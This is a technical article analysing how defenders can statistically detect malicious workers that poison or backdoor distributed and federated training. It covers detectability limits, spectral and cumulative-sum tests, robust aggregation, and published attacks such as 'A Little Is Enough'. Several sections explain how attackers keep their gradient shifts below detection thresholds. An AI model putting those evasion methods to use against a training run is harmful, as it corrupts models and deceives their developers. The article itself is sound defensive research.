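
Contamination can cost more than this extra noise. If nine of the 99 reference workers are malicious too, the test takes about 2,650 steps.

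Measuring the baseline once and reusing it is riskier. If the baseline is the average of M clean values, its error does not shrink as the test continues, so D can never exceed r√M. At r = 0.1, a baseline of 1,000 values limits D to 3.2, so a defender who sets the two error rates equal will still be wrong about 6 percent of the time, however long the test runs. Reaching D = 4.65 requires a baseline of more than 2,165 values. With a baseline of 4,330 values, the test takes another 4,330 steps.

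### A limit on every detector

If the assumptions hold, even a neural network trained to spot attacks cannot improve on the simple sum's figures using the same observations. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019), which studies the same test for a different purpose, shows that processing the observations can never make the two possibilities easier to tell apart. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that its output reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data. Someone trying to find out whether a record was included has the same problem as the defender, who must detect a small shift hidden in Gaussian noise.

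Malicious workers face the same limit when they try to learn something from noisy gradients. In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), they watch one worker's gradients during the first part of training and test whether the mean along a known direction is zero or a fixed negative value. They use the result to infer which of two datasets the worker holds and choose their later behaviour accordingly.

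When the shift varies from step to step, Dong and colleagues' composition rule gives D = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + r_T²). This is an upper limit on D when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, as they do in training. An attacker can lower D by spreading a push over more steps. A push of r = 0.1 at each of 100 steps gives D = 1, but spreading the same total evenly over 10,000 steps gives D = 0.1. To reach the limit, the defender must weight each step by its r, which requires knowing when the attacker pushed hardest.

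A claim that an attack is "undetectable" means little unless it specifies what the defender observes, the error rates and the length of the test. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, a test of 2,165 steps detects an attack at r = 0.01 only about 3 percent of the time, while a test of a million steps is almost certain to detect it. The required length also depends on what the defender observes. If one worker in 100 is malicious with r = 0.1, testing that worker's gradients takes 2,165 steps, but testing the average gradient across all workers takes 216,000.

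If noise in the other components of the same gradient is correlated with noise along the known direction, a defender who knows the covariance can use those components to subtract part of the noise along that direction and do better than r√T.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation still holds when the honest mean changes, as long as the defender knows the mean at every step. If the defender has to estimate it, a small constant error accumulates just as an attack does. An error of 0.02σ in the direction of the suspected attack raises the false-alarm rate of the 2,165-step test from 1 percent to about 8 percent. Over 216,000 steps, the same error shifts the total by more than nine standard deviations, so honest training almost always triggers the alarm. For very quiet attacks, the accuracy of the estimated mean may therefore matter more than the gradient noise.

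A defender also cannot use zero as the expected mean gradient late in training. If the loss is bowl-shaped, a constant push moves the parameters until the honest gradient cancels it. The mean gradient is then zero, as it would be at the end of honest training, so a defender can detect the shift only by knowing what the honest gradient should be at those parameters.

The same restoring force makes saved copies of the parameters a poor substitute for gradients. On a flat loss, the distance a model moves through noise alone grows as √T, according to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). Real losses are not flat, and *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) cites earlier work in which the distance from an untrained starting point grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In its own experiments, which resumed training on already trained convolutional networks, the networks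 kept moving away from where training resumed. The formula r√T describes a sum of gradients, so it does not show how far an honest model should have moved.

Correlation between steps makes a test take longer. The correlation of 0.5 in the earlier example triples the variance, which raises the number of steps needed from 2,165 to about 6,500. A defender who overlooks the correlation and keeps the old threshold gets false alarms 9 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Momentum requires the same kind of correction. Sequential tests, which let the defender stop early, need different thresholds.

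Non-Gaussian noise can make detection easier or harder. For Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian but finite variance, the best test for a small shift needs half as many steps as the table gives, provided the defender knows the shape of the noise. That test gives extreme values less weight than a plain sum would. If the noise is α-stable with α = 1.5 and the defender averages the raw values, the required number of steps grows as 1/r³ instead of 1/r².

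Dong and colleagues proved that many small pieces of non-Gaussian evidence combine into approximately the Gaussian result, if extreme likelihood ratios are rare enough. However, their error bound is at least 0.56/√T for T identical steps, or 0.012 after 2,165 steps. That is larger than a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and over 100 times the rate each test would need if 100 ran simultaneously. The real error may be much smaller, but the defender would have to confirm that on honest gradients.

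The calculation also fails if the attacker changes direction. When the push lies at an angle θ to the tested direction, D shrinks by a factor of cos θ, so an angle of 60 degrees quadruples the number of steps needed. If the push reverses halfway through, its two halves cancel in the sum, though this also cancels much of its effect on the model. If the defender has to guess the direction in a model with a million equally noisy parameters, a random guess typically captures about a thousandth of the push, so the test needs about a million times as many steps.

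## Choosing a test when the direction is unknown

A defender who does not know the direction of the attacker's push can do much better than testing a random direction, but each available test works well only for some ways of spreading the push over the parameters. In the calculations below, r is the length of the whole shift vector divided by σ, the noise in one coordinate. The noise is the same in every coordinate unless stated otherwise.

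Testing a list of candidate attacks keeps the number of steps low. With 1,000 candidate directions, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 2.33 to 4.26 standard deviations. If the true direction is on the list, the test takes about 4,340 steps at r = 0.1, compared with 2,165 for a single known direction.

### Total squared deviation

A defender without such a list can measure how far the gradients have strayed in any direction at all. At each step, the defender subtracts the honest mean from the gradient, which leaves a vector with d components. The defender adds these vectors over T steps and divides the sum by σ√T, so that in honest training every component is a standard Gaussian value. The squared length of the result, Q, then has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A constant shift raises the mean of Q by Tr², so

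D = Tr² ÷ √(2d)

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent and a power of 99 percent require D ≈ 4.65, and therefore T ≈ 4.65√(2d)/r² steps. For r = 0.1 and a million parameters, T is about 658,000, roughly 300 times as many steps as when the direction is known. The number of steps grows with the square root of the number of parameters, d, so a model with 100 times as many parameters needs ten times as many steps.

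If the attacker picks the direction uniformly at random, the best test uses the likelihood ratio averaged over all directions, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That average depends only on the length of the summed vector and increases with it, so a threshold on Q is the best test.

The defender has to add the vectors from all the steps before squaring. Squaring each step's vector first discards the fact that the push always points the same way, so the test would take about 430 billion steps instead of 658,000.

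Q is also very sensitive to errors in the noise estimate. After 658,000 steps, the attack has raised Q by only 0.66 percent. Underestimating the noise variance by 0.66 percent raises Q by about the same amount, so a defender who makes that error will get a false alarm about 99 percent of the time. Correlation between steps has a much larger effect, and a correlation of 0.5 triples Q in honest training.

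### One coordinate at a time

The defender can instead keep a separate running total for each coordinate and raise an alarm when any total is too large. With a million coordinates and unknown signs, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent requires a threshold of 5.73 standard deviations. This test detects the attack quickly if the attacker puts the whole shift into one parameter, but extremely slowly if the attacker spreads it evenly over all of them, because each coordinate then has only a thousandth of the shift's length. A compromise is to divide the parameters into blocks, such as layers, and compute the squared deviation of each block.

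The table gives the steps needed at r = 0.1 in a model with a million parameters. The blocks contain 1,000 parameters each.

| Test | Shift in one parameter | Shift spread over one block | Shift spread over all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known direction | 2,165 | 2,165 | 2,165 |
| Largest single coordinate | 6,500 | 980,000 | 170 million |
| Largest block | 33,000 | 33,000 | 7.4 million |
| Total squared deviation | 658,000 | 658,000 | 658,000 |

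In this example, the coordinate test outperforms the total squared deviation when the attacker uses fewer than about 600 parameters. The crossover is near the square root of d. Statisticians also use an intermediate test, higher criticism, which counts how many coordinates exceed each of many thresholds and compares the counts with those expected by chance.

### "A Little Is Enough"

Many aggregation rules also treat each coordinate separately at a single training step. Baruch and colleagues designed an attack for this setting that changes every parameter slightly, in a consistent direction. Earlier defences relied on the assumption that an attacker must change some parameters greatly to do harm.

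The attack relies on the assumption that honest workers' updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is normal in every coordinate. Under this assumption, the attacker does not need to see the honest updates, because the malicious workers can compute honest updates on their own data and use them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate. Every malicious worker then sends the same vector, which lies z standard deviations from the mean in each coordinate.

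The median limits how large z can be. To place the median at its chosen value, the attacker needs a majority of workers at or beyond that value, including some honest workers whose values happen to lie even further out. With n workers, m of them malicious, the attacker needs s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m such honest workers. Baruch and colleagues set z to the largest value for which Φ(z) is below (n − s)/n. In their example with 50 workers, 24 of them malicious, s is 2 and the fraction is 0.96, so z is 1.75.

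This calculation assumes that the malicious workers' values also follow the normal distribution, but only the 26 honest workers' values do. The correct fraction is 24/26, or 0.923, which lowers z to about 1.43. Even then, at least two honest values lie beyond the malicious one in only about 60 percent of coordinates. With z at 1.75, this happens in 28 percent of coordinates, far below the "high probability" claimed in the paper.

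The experiments used smaller shifts, so the error does not undermine them. Baruch and colleagues divided the data among 51 workers and trained two networks, one with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and one with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10. They first shifted every worker's updates to see how large a shift does harm. A shift of half a standard deviation in every coordinate lowered the best accuracy from 96.1 to 89.0 percent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 28.4 percent on CIFAR-10. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations lowered it to 77.8 percent on MNIST and 17.5 percent on CIFAR-10.

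In the next experiments, the attacker controlled only some of the workers and faced three defences. Krum selects the vector closest to its neighbours, and the trimmed mean averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors, then takes their trimmed mean. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The disruption attack used 20 percent of the workers and a shift of one standard deviation. The backdoor attack used 24 percent and kept every coordinate within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. Its trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image.

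| Aggregation rule | Relative loss of accuracy under disruption | Ordinary accuracy with the backdoor | Triggered images assigned the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

All three defences did worse than plain averaging with no defence, because they discard honest vectors and keep malicious ones. A plain average includes every honest vector, so when 24 percent of workers shift their vectors by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Plain averaging is still not a solution, since a single worker can control the result.

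Krum fails for a different reason than the trimmed mean, because it compares whole vectors. Two honest vectors are both noisy, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ². The malicious vector has almost no noise of its own, so its squared distance from an honest vector is about (1 + z²)dσ². When z is below 1, the malicious vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other. The malicious vectors are also identical, so the distances between them are zero. With 12 malicious workers among 51, Krum selects the vector whose 37 smallest squared distances have the lowest sum. Under ideal noise, that would be a malicious vector if z were below about 1.36. On MNIST, Krum selected malicious vectors even at z = 1.5. Other attackers optimise their vectors directly against distance tests.

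### A normal value in every coordinate

About 16 percent of honest values lie more than one standard deviation (σ) above the mean, so a shift of that size in a single coordinate does not stand out. Across a million coordinates, however, the same shift forms a vector of length 1,000σ, and 20 workers that share it stand out as a group. To find them, the defender can compute the covariance matrix of the workers' updates at one step and find its leading eigenvector, which is the direction in which the updates vary most. The largest eigenvalue is the variance along that direction. The test needs no estimate of the honest mean because it compares the workers with one another.

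If a fraction f of the workers share a shift of length L, they add f(1 − f)L² to the variance along its direction. But the defender has far fewer workers than parameters, so noise alone produces large eigenvalues in the sample covariance matrix. *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) shows how large a real difference in variance must be to stand out from this noise. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is ℓ. With M samples of N variables, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the others only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √(N/M). Below that value, it behaves as if the true variance were 1 in every direction.

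For 100 workers and a million parameters, √(N/M) is 100. With 20 percent malicious workers, the condition becomes 0.16 × (L/σ)² > 100, so the shift must be longer than 25σ. A shift of that length spread evenly over all the coordinates is only 0.025 standard deviations in each. A shift of one standard deviation in every coordinate is 40 times as long. According to the formula of Baik and colleagues, this larger shift would raise the largest eigenvalue from about 10,200σ² to about 170,000σ².

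They proved the theorem only for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, so it doesn't cover this example. For real-valued data, they only conjectured the same threshold. But an approximate calculation from the inner products between the workers' vectors also gives 25σ. In the 100 × 100 table of these products, the shift contributes 16L², which must exceed √(nd)σ² = 10,000σ².

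Adding up each worker's updates over T steps before computing the covariance lowers the threshold to 25σ/√T. A shared shift of r = 0.1 would then reach the threshold after about 62,500 steps. Detection only becomes possible at that point, so reliable detection would take somewhat longer.

### Why total dispersion can fall

The largest eigenvalue measures variation in one direction, and a detector that only measures how widely the updates scatter overall can miss the same attack. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* contains a theorem on this kind of measure. Two copies of a model each average n randomly drawn updates, and a fraction p of the participants add a constant bias b. After one round with step size η, the expected squared distance between the copies is

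(2η²/n) × [p(1 − p)‖b‖² + p tr(Σₘ) + (1 − p) tr(Σₕ)]

where Σₘ and Σₕ are the covariances of the malicious and honest updates. Malicious participants who all send the same vector make tr(Σₘ) zero, which can outweigh the rise from the first term.

In the example with a million parameters and 20 percent malicious workers, honest updates have a total variance of 1,000,000σ². If the malicious vectors are identical and shifted by one standard deviation in every coordinate, the bracket equals 160,000σ² + 0 + 800,000σ² = 960,000σ², so the attack lowers the total variance by 4 percent. Identical malicious vectors lower the variance whenever the shift is below about 1.12 standard deviations per coordinate.

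Poisoning increases the expected divergence only when (1 − p)‖b‖² + tr(Σₘ) − tr(Σₕ) > 0. The paper's introduction states that the increase always occurs, but its appendix corrects this. A defender could also treat unusually low dispersion as suspicious. Malicious workers can evade this check by adding random noise to their vectors until the total dispersion looks normal, but an eigenvalue test could still find their shared direction.

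The paper's simulations with 100 participants and small language models fit this pattern, at least for quiet attacks. Detection was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked case a higher score than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. When attackers scaled up their gradients, the AUC reached about 0.8 in early rounds. For attacks that drifted slowly, it usually stayed between 0.3 and 0.45, which means the attacked cases tended to look more normal than the honest ones. The experiments do not show whether reduced dispersion was the cause.

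### The threshold in "Spectral Sentinel"

In *Spectral Sentinel*, Mishra (2025) claims a much simpler limit for all detectors that use only gradients. The paper's method compares the eigenvalues of the workers' gradients with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes the eigenvalues of pure noise. The limit depends on σ², the variance of honest gradients in each coordinate, and f, the malicious fraction. According to the paper, detection is possible when σ²f² is below 0.25, but above that value no such detector can reliably separate attacks from honest variation.

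This number cannot be universal, because σ² depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies every gradient by 10 and its variance by 100. If the defender also divides the learning rate by 10, plain SGD produces the same model at every step, and the attack is as easy to detect as before. But σ²f² could rise from 0.01 to 1, from well below the supposed limit to well above it. The threshold derived from Baik and colleagues does not have this problem, because it depends on L/σ, and rescaling the loss changes L and σ by the same factor.

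The claimed limit also does not depend on the size of the attack, yet a worker that sends a vector a million standard deviations from the mean is easy to detect whatever the value of σ²f². The proof relies on the claim that, above the limit, malicious gradients can match the mean and variance of honest ones. But gradients with the honest mean do not shift the average, so the proof does not cover the attacks that a mean-shift detector is supposed to find.

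Mishra reports detection rates of 96 to 98 percent with 10 to 49 percent malicious workers, but σ²f² never exceeds 0.056 in the table of these results. In a separate plot, detection drops sharply from 97 to 45 percent at σ²f² = 0.25. Mishra also reports that added privacy noise allowed 82.5 percent detection above the limit. If the server adds that noise after receiving the gradients, this result contradicts the claim that detection is impossible there, because the server could run the same procedure on the gradients it already has.

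Some of the experiments are still relevant to eigenvalue tests. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, with 30 percent of workers malicious, a vision transformer reached 76.3 percent accuracy with the spectral filter and 58.4 percent with the best alternative. Accuracy without an attack was 81.7 percent. Detection fell to 73.2 percent when malicious workers coordinated changes that affected only a few directions in selected parts of a transformer.

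### Unequal noise and heavy tails

The 25σ threshold assumes equal noise in every direction, but real gradients are noisier in some directions than others. If the k^(−1.3) curve that Xie and colleagues found in a small network held for a million directions, the noisiest direction would account for about 26 percent of the total noise variance. If 20 percent of workers all shifted every coordinate by one standard deviation in the same direction, they would add variance equal to only 16 percent of that total. The leading eigenvector would then reflect ordinary variation among honest workers, and the attack's direction would rank second.

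Total squared deviation also performs worse, because a few noisy directions dominate the sum. On the same curve, it would need roughly 300 times as many steps as it would if the total variance were the same but spread equally across directions.

Heavy-tailed noise also raises the threshold, because one honest worker with an unusually long gradient can produce a large eigenvalue on its own. If the squared lengths of the noise vectors follow an exponential distribution, as Merrill and colleagues' estimates from single documents suggested, the largest squared length among 100 workers is typically about five times the average. A shared shift would then have to be about 500σ long, instead of 25σ, to produce the largest eigenvalue. Gradient lengths vary less when each worker averages over many documents, and a defender can scale all vectors to the same length before the test.

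### Spectral signatures and whitening

With many examples and few dimensions, a defender can detect a much smaller shift. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poisoned images using the values that a trained network computes in one of its later layers. For each class, they found the leading direction of variation and scored each image by its squared deviation along that direction. They then removed the images with the highest scores and retrained the network.

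"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" gives a condition under which projecting the examples onto their direction of greatest variance separates the poisoned ones from the clean ones. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction. If the squared distance between the two groups' means is at least 6σ²/ε, there is a threshold along that direction that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples exceed and all but a fraction ε of the poisoned examples exceed. The required distance is 5.5σ when 20 percent of the examples are poisoned, 11σ at 5 percent and 77σ at 0.1 percent. The proof assumes finite variance but not Gaussian noise.

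The condition applies when the defender knows the exact covariance. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues raise the constant from 6 to 10 and require the number of examples, n, to be on the order of d log n/ε. With a million dimensions (d) and 20 percent poison (ε), that is about 90 million vectors, ignoring constant factors, while a single training step with 100 workers provides 100.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with 250 or 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000. In most runs, the filter left ten or fewer poisoned images, and after retraining, the backdoor succeeded about as rarely as in a clean model. The lengths of the vectors separated poisoned images from clean ones poorly. The method did not work on the raw pixels, because the poisoned images moved apart from the clean ones only when the network learned the trigger.

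In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) applied a similar test to gradients of the loss with respect to an image's pixels rather than the model's parameters. The leading eigenvector resembled the trigger pattern, and the method identified the attacker's target class in all 18 experiments. Their bound on the number of misclassified examples shrinks as the poison signal grows relative to the noise and as the share of poisoned examples rises.

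An attacker can keep the separation between poisoned and clean data small. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had features close to those of clean images from the target class. The experimenters ran the spectral test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to examine. The test flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes, none of these were poisoned. Spectral scores are still used, for example in *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for removing backdoors in federated learning.

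Whitening partly corrects for unequal noise by dividing the data in each direction by the clean standard deviation in that direction. Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 1 in all the others, and an attacker shifts a tenth of the examples by 0.5 along the first. The shift is five standard deviations, but it raises the variance in that direction only from 0.01 to 0.0325, far below the variance of 1 in the others. After whitening, the variance is 3.25 in that direction and 1 in the others, so the leading eigenvector lies along the shift.

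SPECTRE, a defence that Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, uses whitening and estimates the covariance with a robust method that limits the influence of poisoned examples. The robust estimate is necessary, according to *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022). If the defender whitens with the covariance of all examples, including the poisoned ones, the variance becomes 1 in every direction and the leading eigenvector is no more likely to point towards the poison than in any other direction.

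Whitening does not help a defender when poisoned and clean examples overlap. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on datasets that an attacker had poisoned while compressing them into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE separated the poison well on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, but its accuracy never exceeded 50 percent on STL10, another image collection. Whitening raw gradients is also impractical because 100 workers supply too few gradients to estimate the covariance of a million parameters. The defender must first reduce each gradient to far fewer dimensions, and whitening cannot expose the poison if that reduction removes the shift it caused.

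### Shifts in a few parameters

An attacker who changes few parameters can stay hidden from tests that compare whole vectors, because the remaining parameters look normal. In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) confined several existing attacks to a small part of the network and adjusted the result to resemble an honest update in distance and direction. The table gives the resulting models' error rates on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, when 10 of the 50 participants were malicious and all participants had similar data. Without an attack, the error rate was 10 to 13 percent. Sign-flipping reverses the honest update, and min-max is one of the attacks optimised against distance tests.

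| Aggregation rule | Sign-flipping, all parameters | Sign-flipping, few parameters | Min-max, all parameters | Min-max, few parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 94.3% | 66.7% | 18.3% | 70.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 10.8% | 76.4% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Bulyan | 12.6% | 37.9% | 33.0% | 32.7% |
| Median | 13.6% | 52.3% | 18.3% | 51.4% |
| FLTrust | 11.4% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 30.3% |

Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of attack and aggregation rule. Confining the attack made it more harmful in 23 of them when the participants' data was similar, and also in 23 when it differed. The distances that Multi-Krum uses were almost the same for malicious and honest participants throughout training. FLTrust, which compares each update with one computed on trusted data, resisted sign-flipping but not min-max. The effect was weaker with only 5 malicious participants. Multi-Krum's error rate rose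 from 10.8 to 16.2 percent under sign-flipping and from 11.8 to 36.1 percent under min-max.

Such shifts may still be detectable, since most of the defences in these results combined all parameters into one distance or limited extreme values at a single step. In the earlier example with a million parameters, testing blocks separately reduced the time to find a shift within one block from 658,000 steps to 33,000. A defender who does not know how the attacker spreads the shift across parameters can run the coordinate, block and total tests together, giving each a third of the permitted false alarms. Under ideal noise, this makes each test take less than 10 percent longer.

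## Adding up evidence over many training steps

A rule that examines each training step separately cannot use an attack's consistency. Suppose a malicious worker pushes at r = 0.1 along a known direction for 2,165 steps. If a defender tests each step separately and accepts a 1 percent chance of any false alarm over the whole period, the threshold must be 4.43 standard deviations. The attack then has only a 1.6 percent chance of triggering an alarm, whereas testing the sum of the same values would have a 99 percent chance of detecting it. Lowering the threshold to 2.33 and counting how often a worker exceeds it helps somewhat. An honest worker would exceed it about 22 times and the malicious one about 28 times, but the count varies by about five by chance, so counting takes roughly 11 times as many steps as summing.

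### Why the defender has to remember who sent what

The median, Krum and most other aggregation rules also use only the current step's gradients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) studies attacks that exploit this, called time-coupled attacks. The malicious workers keep each change within the noise, and the changes accumulate over many steps. The paper proves that no rule can reliably reach the minimum of the loss if it ignores which worker sent which gradient.

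The proof constructs two situations that such a rule cannot tell apart. Both have 500 workers and a bowl-shaped loss with a single parameter. In the first, every worker is honest, and each gradient has a 1 in 60 chance of being 7.7σ lower than usual. Because these low values are genuine, they lower the true gradient by 0.13σ and move the minimum. In the second, honest workers always send the usual value, but 50 malicious workers together send as many low values at each step as chance would have produced in the first. Either way, about eight of the 500 gradients are low in a typical step. A rule that uses only the collection of gradients does the same thing in both, so it must be wrong in at least one.

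The resulting excess loss is on the order of fσ²/μ, where μ is the curvature of the bowl, and more training does not reduce it. The proof requires at least 4(1 + ln T) malicious workers, so 50 are enough for runs of up to nearly 100,000 steps.

A record of which workers sent the low gradients would distinguish the two situations. After 600 steps, each of the 500 workers would have sent about ten of them in the first situation. In the second, 50 workers would have sent about 100 each and the other 450 none. The defender therefore needs to keep a separate record for each worker. Many ordinary training runs keep a running average of the combined update, but this does not help because the average is the same regardless of who sent the low gradients. The theorem does not apply to a defender with trusted data, who could compute the true gradient independently.

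### Worker momentum and centred clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy in which each worker sends its momentum instead of its latest gradient:

new momentum = (1 − β) × gradient + β × old momentum

The server then combines the momentums by centred clipping. It subtracts the previous step's result, called the centre, from each worker's momentum and shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to length τ. It then averages the differences and adds the average to the centre. If a fraction f of the workers are malicious, they can move the result by at most fτ, whatever they send.

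Clipping also avoids a fault that median-like rules have even when every worker is honest. If gradients are +1 or −1 with equal probability, their mean is zero, but the median of an odd number of them is always +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 16 honest workers, making each digit class half as common as the one before. Unlike centred clipping, rules based on the median reached only 75 percent accuracy, the share of the two most common classes, because they discarded gradients from the rare classes as outliers.

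The effect of momentum on the noise follows from the weights. A gradient that is k steps old has a weight of (1 − β)βᵏ. These weights add up to almost 1 after enough steps, so a constant shift δ survives in full. Independent noise partly cancels, and its variance becomes

σ² × (1 − β)² × (1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ² × (1 − β)/(1 + β)

| β | Noise variance falls to | r for a fixed shift rises by a factor of | Steps until 90% of a new shift appears |
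|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/19 | 4.4 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 1/199 | 14 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 1/1,999 | 45 | 2,300 |

These gains apply to a fixed shift, but a malicious worker can send any vector, including one that resembles an honest momentum. It can still place its vector the same number of standard deviations from the mean, which leaves r unchanged. Because momentum reduces the standard deviation, the shift at that r can be only 1/4.4 as large at β = 0.9 and 1/14 as large at β = 0.99. Momentum thus mainly limits the harm an attacker can hide in the noise. It gives a detector no information beyond what the sum of the gradients provides. At β = 0.99, a fixed shift with r = 0.1 has a detectability index of only 1.4 in a single momentum vector, and raising the index to 4.65 would require β of about 0.9991.

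Karimireddy and colleagues proved that with worker momentum and a suitable aggregation rule, the average squared length of the true gradient tends to zero at a rate of about σ√((1/n + f)/T), ignoring constants. With 25 workers, five of them malicious, the bound takes about six times as many steps to reach a given value as it would if all 25 were honest. Achieving this rate requires 1 − β to shrink roughly as 1/√T, so in longer runs the momentum must average gradients over more steps.

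The constants are too large for the bound to be very informative about a real run. For centred clipping, the proof allows a squared error of up to 4,000f times the expected squared distance between two honest vectors, where f is the fraction of workers that are malicious. When f is 0.1, the factor is 400. The proof also covers no more than about 10 percent malicious workers, a limit that *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) calls clearly sub-optimal.

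The experiments went well beyond that limit. Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, batches of 32 per worker and β set to 0, 0.9 or 0.99. Without momentum, "A Little Is Enough" substantially reduced accuracy under every robust rule they tested, including centred clipping. Momentum generally improved all the rules, and centred clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy reached without an attack. The main text gives five malicious workers for this attack and the appendix gives eleven, but only eleven fits the reported shift of 1.06 standard deviations. They calculated that shift from the honest workers alone, which avoids the error in the original formula. They ran some experiments only twice.

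El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault had already studied worker momentum in *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-Resilient Learning* (2021). *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) credits them with being the first to discuss its value against malicious workers. It also reports that their extensive experiments showed momentum helping some robust rules withstand "A Little Is Enough" and a second attack, which manipulates the average to reverse the direction of progress. The 2022 paper reports similar benefits for a wider range of attacks and rules. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) extends the method by combining robust aggregation of worker momentums with Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each update.

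### Concentration tests

Momentum gives old gradients less and less weight. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) instead keeps running totals for each worker over the whole run and compares them between workers. The totals include the gradients themselves and their products with the distance the parameters have moved. Honest workers compute gradients at the same parameters, so changes in the true gradient cancel when the defender compares two such workers, leaving only noise. As in a fixed-length test, a constant push grows faster than this noise over many steps. The guarantees hold for convex losses. As the malicious fraction approaches zero, the method needs no more data or time than ordinary SGD.

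*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to losses like those of neural networks. Its algorithm, SafeguardSGD, adds up each worker's gradients over windows of limited length and removes workers whose totals are too far from the majority's.

*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) gives explicit constants for a closely related filter. If every honest gradient lies within V of the true gradient, then with high probability the averages of N gradients from any two honest workers lie within CV/√N of each other, where C = √(8 ln(16n²T)) for n workers and T steps. The filter searches for a worker whose average is within that distance of the averages of more than half of all workers, and drops every worker whose average is more than twice that distance from it.

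For 25 workers and 100,000 steps, C is about 12.9. If a defender applied the filter to averages over the whole run, a malicious worker could stay within the limit with an average push of about 0.26V after 10,000 steps, but only 0.08V after 100,000. The permitted average push shrinks as the run gets longer, so a time-coupled attack can't keep doing the same harm at every step indefinitely.

Such a filter can still miss very quiet attacks, because V bounds the length of the whole noise vector. In the earlier example with a million equally noisy parameters, V is at least 1,000σ. A push of r = 0.1 would take tens of billions of steps to cross the limit, while a test on the total squared deviation would detect it in 658,000. One advantage of the filter is that it does not need a precise estimate of the noise variance.

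Karimireddy and colleagues criticise the assumption behind these bounds because even Gaussian noise has no fixed maximum. They also note that SafeguardSGD decides whose gradients to accept using only the record up to the previous step, so a worker with a clean record can always get one harmful vector through. In their test, four of ten workers behaved honestly until step 2,000 and then sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 100 million. SafeguardSGD removed them one step later, but by then the model could not recover. Centred clipping withstood the attack. Limiting the length of each vector would close this gap in SafeguardSGD, but it would not settle how long removal should last. If removal is permanent, every false alarm excludes an honest worker for good, while clearing the list of suspects at the end of each window lets malicious workers return.

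### Cumulative sums

Detection is also slow when the record covers the whole run and the attack starts late. If a worker is honest for 100,000 steps and then pushes at r = 0.1, the noise already in its total delays detection. D reaches 4.65 after about 15,800 steps of attack, compared with 2,165 if the attack begins at the start of the record.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids this by discarding evidence that a worker has been honest. It adds up the log likelihood ratio step by step, but never lets the total fall below zero:

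new total = max(0, old total + r × x/σ − r²/2)

In honest training, each step lowers the total by r²/2 on average, so it stays near zero apart from chance excursions. During an attack, each step raises it by r²/2 on average, and the defender raises an alarm when it passes a threshold h. A threshold equal to the natural logarithm of the desired mean time between false alarms is always high enough. The average delay is then about

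ln(mean time between false alarms) ÷ (r²/2)

For r = 0.1 and one false alarm per 100,000 steps, the formula gives a delay of 11.5/0.005, or about 2,300 steps. It overestimates the delay when r is small. A finer calculation, which treats the total as a continuous random walk, gives a threshold of about 6.2 and an average delay of about 1,050 steps. With 100 workers, each worker's test must be limited to one false alarm per 10 million steps to keep the same overall rate, which raises the delay to about 1,960 steps.

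If a defender repeats the fixed-length test of 2,165 steps, an attack that begins partway through one test may go unnoticed until the end of the next. CUSUM with the same false-alarm rate, one per 216,500 steps, detects an attack after about 1,200 steps on average, no matter when the attack begins.

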